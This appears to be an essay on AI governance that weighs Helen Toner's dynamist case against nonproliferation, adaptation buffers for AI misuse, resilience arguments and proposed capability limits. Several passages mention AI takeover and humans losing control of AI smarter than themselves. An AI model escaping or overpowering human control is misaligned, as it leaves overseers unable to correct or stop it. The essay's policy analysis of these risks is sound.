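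Vaintrob uses Toner's essay to support a broader principle, that people alive now shouldn't lock in the future. Toner mostly worries about a small group ruling over everyone else alive. Vaintrob cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that if even a democratic, worldwide process settled the future within one generation, it would involve very few people compared with all those it affected. This extends Toner's case against aiming for a fixed end state to imply that a single project run by the United Nations with everyone's consent would still be a mistake if later generations couldn't undo its choices.

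Vaintrob writes that humanity already has a great deal of power over the future and can't simply give it up. But she thinks any long-term system of government people designed today would be "trash", so she would rather they worked out how to hand power responsibly to the next generation of decision-makers. She wants limits just firm enough to prevent atrocities and future Stalins without freezing everything else. She admits this will be hard to get right, and like Toner, she doesn't say where the limits should be.

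Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who recommended Postrel's book to Toner, defends dynamism with far fewer reservations than she does. His Civitas Institute page lists an April 2025 conversation with Postrel and a June 2025 essay, *Defending Technological Dynamism & the Freedom to Innovate in the Age of AI*. The essay came out less than a month after Toner's, though that doesn't show he was replying to her.

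Thierer's main idea is "permissionless innovation", which the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* describes as the view that society does best when inventors don't need approval in advance. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls a "mother, may I" approach. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he acknowledged many hybrids between the two but argued that what mattered most was which end the law started from. Toner also seems to start nearer the permissive end, since she treats friction as an exception, but that exception covers the most capable open models.

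Toner and Thierer differ more over what to fear. In his testimony for *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (2025), Thierer complained that legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months, many of them top-down and bureaucratic. He asked Congress to picture an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions and compliance requirements. Toner also worries about rules that protect big companies, but compulsory disclosures and audits would add to that entrepreneur's paperwork unless they applied only to the largest developers.

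In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Thierer cited his June essay and argued against fragmented state regulation. Postrel's fifth rule could support either side of that dispute. State laws might be the competing sets of rules she wants, with legislators learning from one another's mistakes. But a stylist who dislikes a salon chain's rules can leave, while a developer who offers a model online can't easily avoid a large state like California. Whether a dynamist should favour a single national law therefore depends partly on whether experiments by states or by developers matter more.

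Thierer and Toner disagree about China. Thierer told Congress in another statement that China would win if "fear-based policies" held back American AI. Toner, in Senate testimony quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, said that the winner of any AI race between the two countries would be the AI. If she is right, the race itself threatens human agency, and a policy that speeds it up in the name of dynamism could defeat its own purpose.

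Postrel's ideas can also support a case against AI regulation in general. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* combines her distinction with Thierer's permissionless innovation, which it describes as responding to actual challenges instead of heading off theoretical ones. That approach is sensible for a product that a company can withdraw after the first injuries, but the friction Toner proposes is for frontier models that no one could withdraw.

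## Can society adapt fast enough?

Delaying a model's release helps only if people use the time to prepare. Toner has developed this point more fully for misuse than for any other danger, mainly in response to people who would prefer to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Toner thinks *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes an unusually clear case for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to guard advanced AI chips the way they guard enriched uranium, so that terrorists and small pariah states can't get AI that would help them make weapons. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had limited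 expertise, yet they killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. With AI guidance, a similar group might make a pathogen, which would keep spreading on its own.

The plan has three parts. Compute security means knowing where the chips are. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would visit data centres, and a chip could switch itself off after crossing an unauthorised border. Information security means protecting the trained parameters of dangerous models from terrorist hackers and from insiders who want to publish them. The plan treats it as doubtful that companies could keep out a superpower's spies and doesn't require them to, but it does call for an international agreement against publishing any model with the skills of an expert virologist. AI security covers models that the public uses online. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and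 outputs, and check the identity of researchers who need riskier abilities.

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't trust society to defend itself, because they think attackers have the advantage. A virus multiplies while scientists are still working on a treatment. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a system's software, and operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known flaws in place for years because they can't stop the system to install a fix or because the software's maker has gone out of business.

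This centralizes control over chips and model weights, but it doesn't require a single developer. Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they expect would provoke China into hostile countermeasures. They also think making developers liable for misuse may work better than licensing them.

### Why the restrictions would wear out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a newsletter post from April 2025, Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that the world isn't ready. But she objects to restricting access indefinitely, which she thinks would fail and damage freedom.

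Her reason is that once somebody has reached a given level of AI ability, the cost of reaching it again drops fast, even though each new best model costs more to train than the last. She told 80,000 Hours that AlexNet, an image-recognition system, was very hard to build in 2012 and is now very easy and cheap. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

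Toner imagines a world, unlike ours, in which engineers keep finding ways to make a bomb from less uranium at lower enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and they would still miss more and more bombs.

Toner therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the most capable systems of the time from those aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. The most capable systems need huge clusters that a government can find, while systems with a given capability keep getting cheaper to build. Export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who assembles hundreds of thousands. Toner can thus see a use for chip controls while opposing nonproliferation as a defence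 against terrorists.

Toner suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want milder restrictions than they seem to. When she presses them, they often say they expect AI to progress so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly, and that they want open releases delayed by a year or two. They are also at least as worried about AI takeover as about hackers and bioterrorists, but they talk about the latter because those threats sound more respectable. Toner has few objections to this position, but she thinks its supporters should state it openly.

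### Working out the buffer

An adaptation buffer is the time between when people foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. Toner wants governments, companies and local authorities to use this time urgently. They could teach power grid operators what to expect, and build the best models into common security software before attackers have anything comparable. They could also prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She stresses that these are only examples and that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

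Suppose experts foresee a hacking capability at month 0, a leading company reaches it at month 5, and an open-weight model matches it at month 17. Defenders then have a buffer of 17 months, so if they need 18 months to prepare, they will be one month late. These numbers and the variations below are illustrative.

| Case | Frontier reaches capability | Lag before open release | Added delay | Buffer | Defenders needing 18 months |
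|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Month 5 | 12 months | None | 17 months | 1 month late |
| Release delay | Month 5 | 12 months | 6 months | 23 months | 5 months to spare |
| Short lag | Month 5 | 4 months | None | 9 months | 9 months late |
| Short lag and release delay | Month 5 | 4 months | 6 months | 15 months | 3 months late |

In the first two cases, a modest delay gives defenders the time they need, provided every developer able to release such a model observes it. With a short lag, the same delay isn't enough unless experts also foresee the capability three months earlier or defenders work faster. Toner recommends better forecasting alongside limited delays, and praises companies for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons. By April 2025 she thought the buffer had begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens.

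Some people reject the approach because they think nothing they could do with the time would be adequate. Wiblin raised this objection with Toner in the 80,000 Hours interview. If amateurs could easily create new pandemics, he said, fighting each one might be so expensive that society would have to stop people from creating them. He had recently interviewed Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who has a plan for making society very resilient to pandemics, but Wiblin said the plan would be hard to carry out and might not work. In hindsight, he said, nonproliferation might unfortunately turn out to have been the only option.

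Toner replied, "They will proliferate anyway." This is a good reason not to rely on restriction, but vaccines would still take just as long to arrive. If the pessimists are right about biological defences and Toner is right about proliferation, restriction and adaptation both fail.

She also thinks people overstate how inevitable severe misuse is. One reader told her how easily someone could dump toxic chemicals into a water supply after the treatment stage. Someone else mentioned a video about making a bomb from materials obtained after airport security. She found both examples encouraging because she didn't know of anyone who had done either. The FBI watches terrorist groups, chatbots refuse to help, and authorities might contain a biological attack early. This reasoning is less reassuring for a contagious disease than for poisoned water, because a single successful release could be enough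 to cause a catastrophe.

Toner concedes that buffers address misuse, not loss of control. People have long experience of new technologies giving bad actors more powerful tools, but none of living with machines smarter than themselves, so she is much less confident that adapting over time would help. Even against misuse, she thinks society's chances are poor if several new threats arrive within a few years.

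### Why governments neglect resilience

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", made a related case in 2026, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these it does, the stronger they think its justification must be.

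They put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at "at most a few months, not years". A government that wanted to keep a capability from terrorists for longer would have to restrict open-weight models and even online access to capable closed ones. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For years, for example, free programs have found software vulnerabilities at a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made running them a standard protection. They admit that the early internet was still painful, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

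Their estimate is bad for adaptation as well as nonproliferation. A lag of a few months puts the world nearer the bottom half of the table than the top. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before deployment could give defenders time. This position is close to Toner's precautionary friction.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience is neglected because it is hard to organise. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to share warnings, and schools, hospitals and small utilities have to act on them. In the United States, decades of accumulating veto points and procedures have made such cooperation very difficult. Restricting an AI company requires only the executive branch, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the business that created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking.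 That would be worth doing anyway, but if their explanation is right, governments seem unlikely to manage it within a few months.

### The evidence from 2026

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software designed for security testing with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Dangerous capabilities had spread, as Toner expected, and the resellers show that keeping a model's weights private doesn't stop the wrong people from using it.

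None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new. That supports the case for resilience, since organisations could have prevented much of the harm by taking basic security measures. But many hadn't taken them, even though the NCSC had repeatedly told them to, which shows that defenders can be late even when they know what to do.

AI is also helping defenders. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. But a patch protects only those who install it, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect defenders to fall behind on installing them. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also warns that defenders can't use AI the way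 attackers can.

A new buffer may already have begun. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC announced on 1 December that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the government's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no planted flaw. If open-weight models still trail by the four to seven months that the institute measured earlier, anyone might be able to run a model this capable starting sometime between April and July 2027. The NCSC wants IT teams to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, and on this estimate they have less than 18 months to learn how.

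The evidence on biology is more reassuring, but older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical know-how, which a chatbot can't simply supply. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and because it tested models from mid-2025, it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

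### Manheim on stable rules

Defending hospitals and power grids requires many people to cooperate, and David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that fast technological change makes cooperation harder. He wrote "The Fragility of Naive Dynamism" in response to Toner's essay on Postrel.

He starts from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet if both cheat, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If they expect to meet many more times, cooperating can be the better choice, because the other player can punish cheating in the next round. But they need to know roughly what the next round will be like. People can plan around the roll of a die because they know the odds, but not around a game whose pay-offs keep changing, and they may not even know whether they are still playing the same game.

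Postrel's fishers at Alanya had the kind of stability Manheim has in mind, though he doesn't mention them. Their rota would have been useless if new boats had changed the value of every fishing spot each season. Manheim thinks rapid change does the most damage to Postrel's third and fifth rules. People can't easily make enduring promises about a technology that may be unrecognisable in two years, and competing sets of rules need time to develop.

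Manheim argues that neither libertarian dynamism nor authoritarian stasis works when change is fast enough. He draws on Alvin Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock*, which warned that accelerating change would disorient people and destabilise societies. Toffler also thought that technocratic planning was too slow to keep up.

Manheim also thinks the word "progress" covers two different things. Building more housing, energy and transport changes life in largely predictable ways, and he wants governments to remove obstacles to it. Advanced AI and bioengineering, by contrast, could transform the conditions under which everyone cooperates. It isn't always easy to tell the two apart in advance. In 1910 a car must have seemed like just a better way to travel than a horse, but Manheim himself credits it with helping to cause the sexual revolution, because it let young people get away from their neighbours.

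This leads Manheim to replace Bostrom's urn, in which one hand draws one ball at a time. He pictures many people moving civilisation through a vast space of possible technologies at a speed no one controls. Most inventions barely alter its course. Some bring it to a fork. Machine vision and big data, for example, made stable dictatorships possible but not inevitable. A few parts of the space are attractors, which in mathematics are states that a system tends towards and then stays in. Extinction and perpetual dictatorship would both qualify. The picture suits Toner's argument better than the urn does, because a tyranny set up to prevent extinction would also end dynamism. It is still a metaphor, though, and can't be used to measure how close an attractor is.

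Manheim says that Toner chose the right distinction and that he doesn't think they disagree. He criticizes unbounded acceleration and the habit of admiring disruption for its own sake. Toner holds neither view, since she wants delays for some models and insists that humans stay in charge. His criticism applies better to people who, like Thierer, start from permissionless innovation. But it still affects her proposals, because audits, competing standards and adaptation buffers all take time, and she admits that buffers may fail if AI moves too fast.

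They differ more in what they ask for. Manheim wants building to go ahead, extreme caution about a few technologies, and "an active choice about whether or not to build smarter-than-human AI", rather than a moderate pace for everything. He thinks society should make that choice collectively instead of leaving it to the people most eager to take risks, but he doesn't say how. He rejects more technocratic planning and choke points, and puts his hopes in norms and culture. But a norm wouldn't stop a determined company that disagreed with it, and any institution that could stop such a company would be exercising central control.

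### Would slowing down help?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that AI labs agree on limits to AI's capabilities, with safeguards required before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

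Slower progress at the frontier could help a dynamic society, even though limits sound stasist. In the short-lag case above, if the leading company reached the capability at month 14 instead of month 5, the buffer would grow from nine months to the 18 that defenders need. Institutions would also have more time to settle, which is Manheim's concern. Slower developers could catch up, and everyone would still be free to compete below the limit. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* describes a similar hope, that distributing power broadly would let more of the world help build resilience.

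If a few leading labs agreed on the limit among themselves, smaller developers and the public would have no say. A dynamist limit would need publicly stated reasons and a way for outsiders to challenge it. It would also need a good measure of capability, which doesn't exist yet. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

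A limit would also get harder to enforce over time. At first it would be a frontier target, and governments could police it by watching the largest clusters. Toner thinks some of the chip features that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. But open-weight models would keep improving until they reached the limit too, so society would have to be able to cope with everyone having AI that capable. If the limit stayed in place after that, the cost of exceeding it would keep falling until many groups could afford to. The limit would then be a fixed-capability target, and enforcing it would take the intrusive monitoring that Toner set out to avoid.
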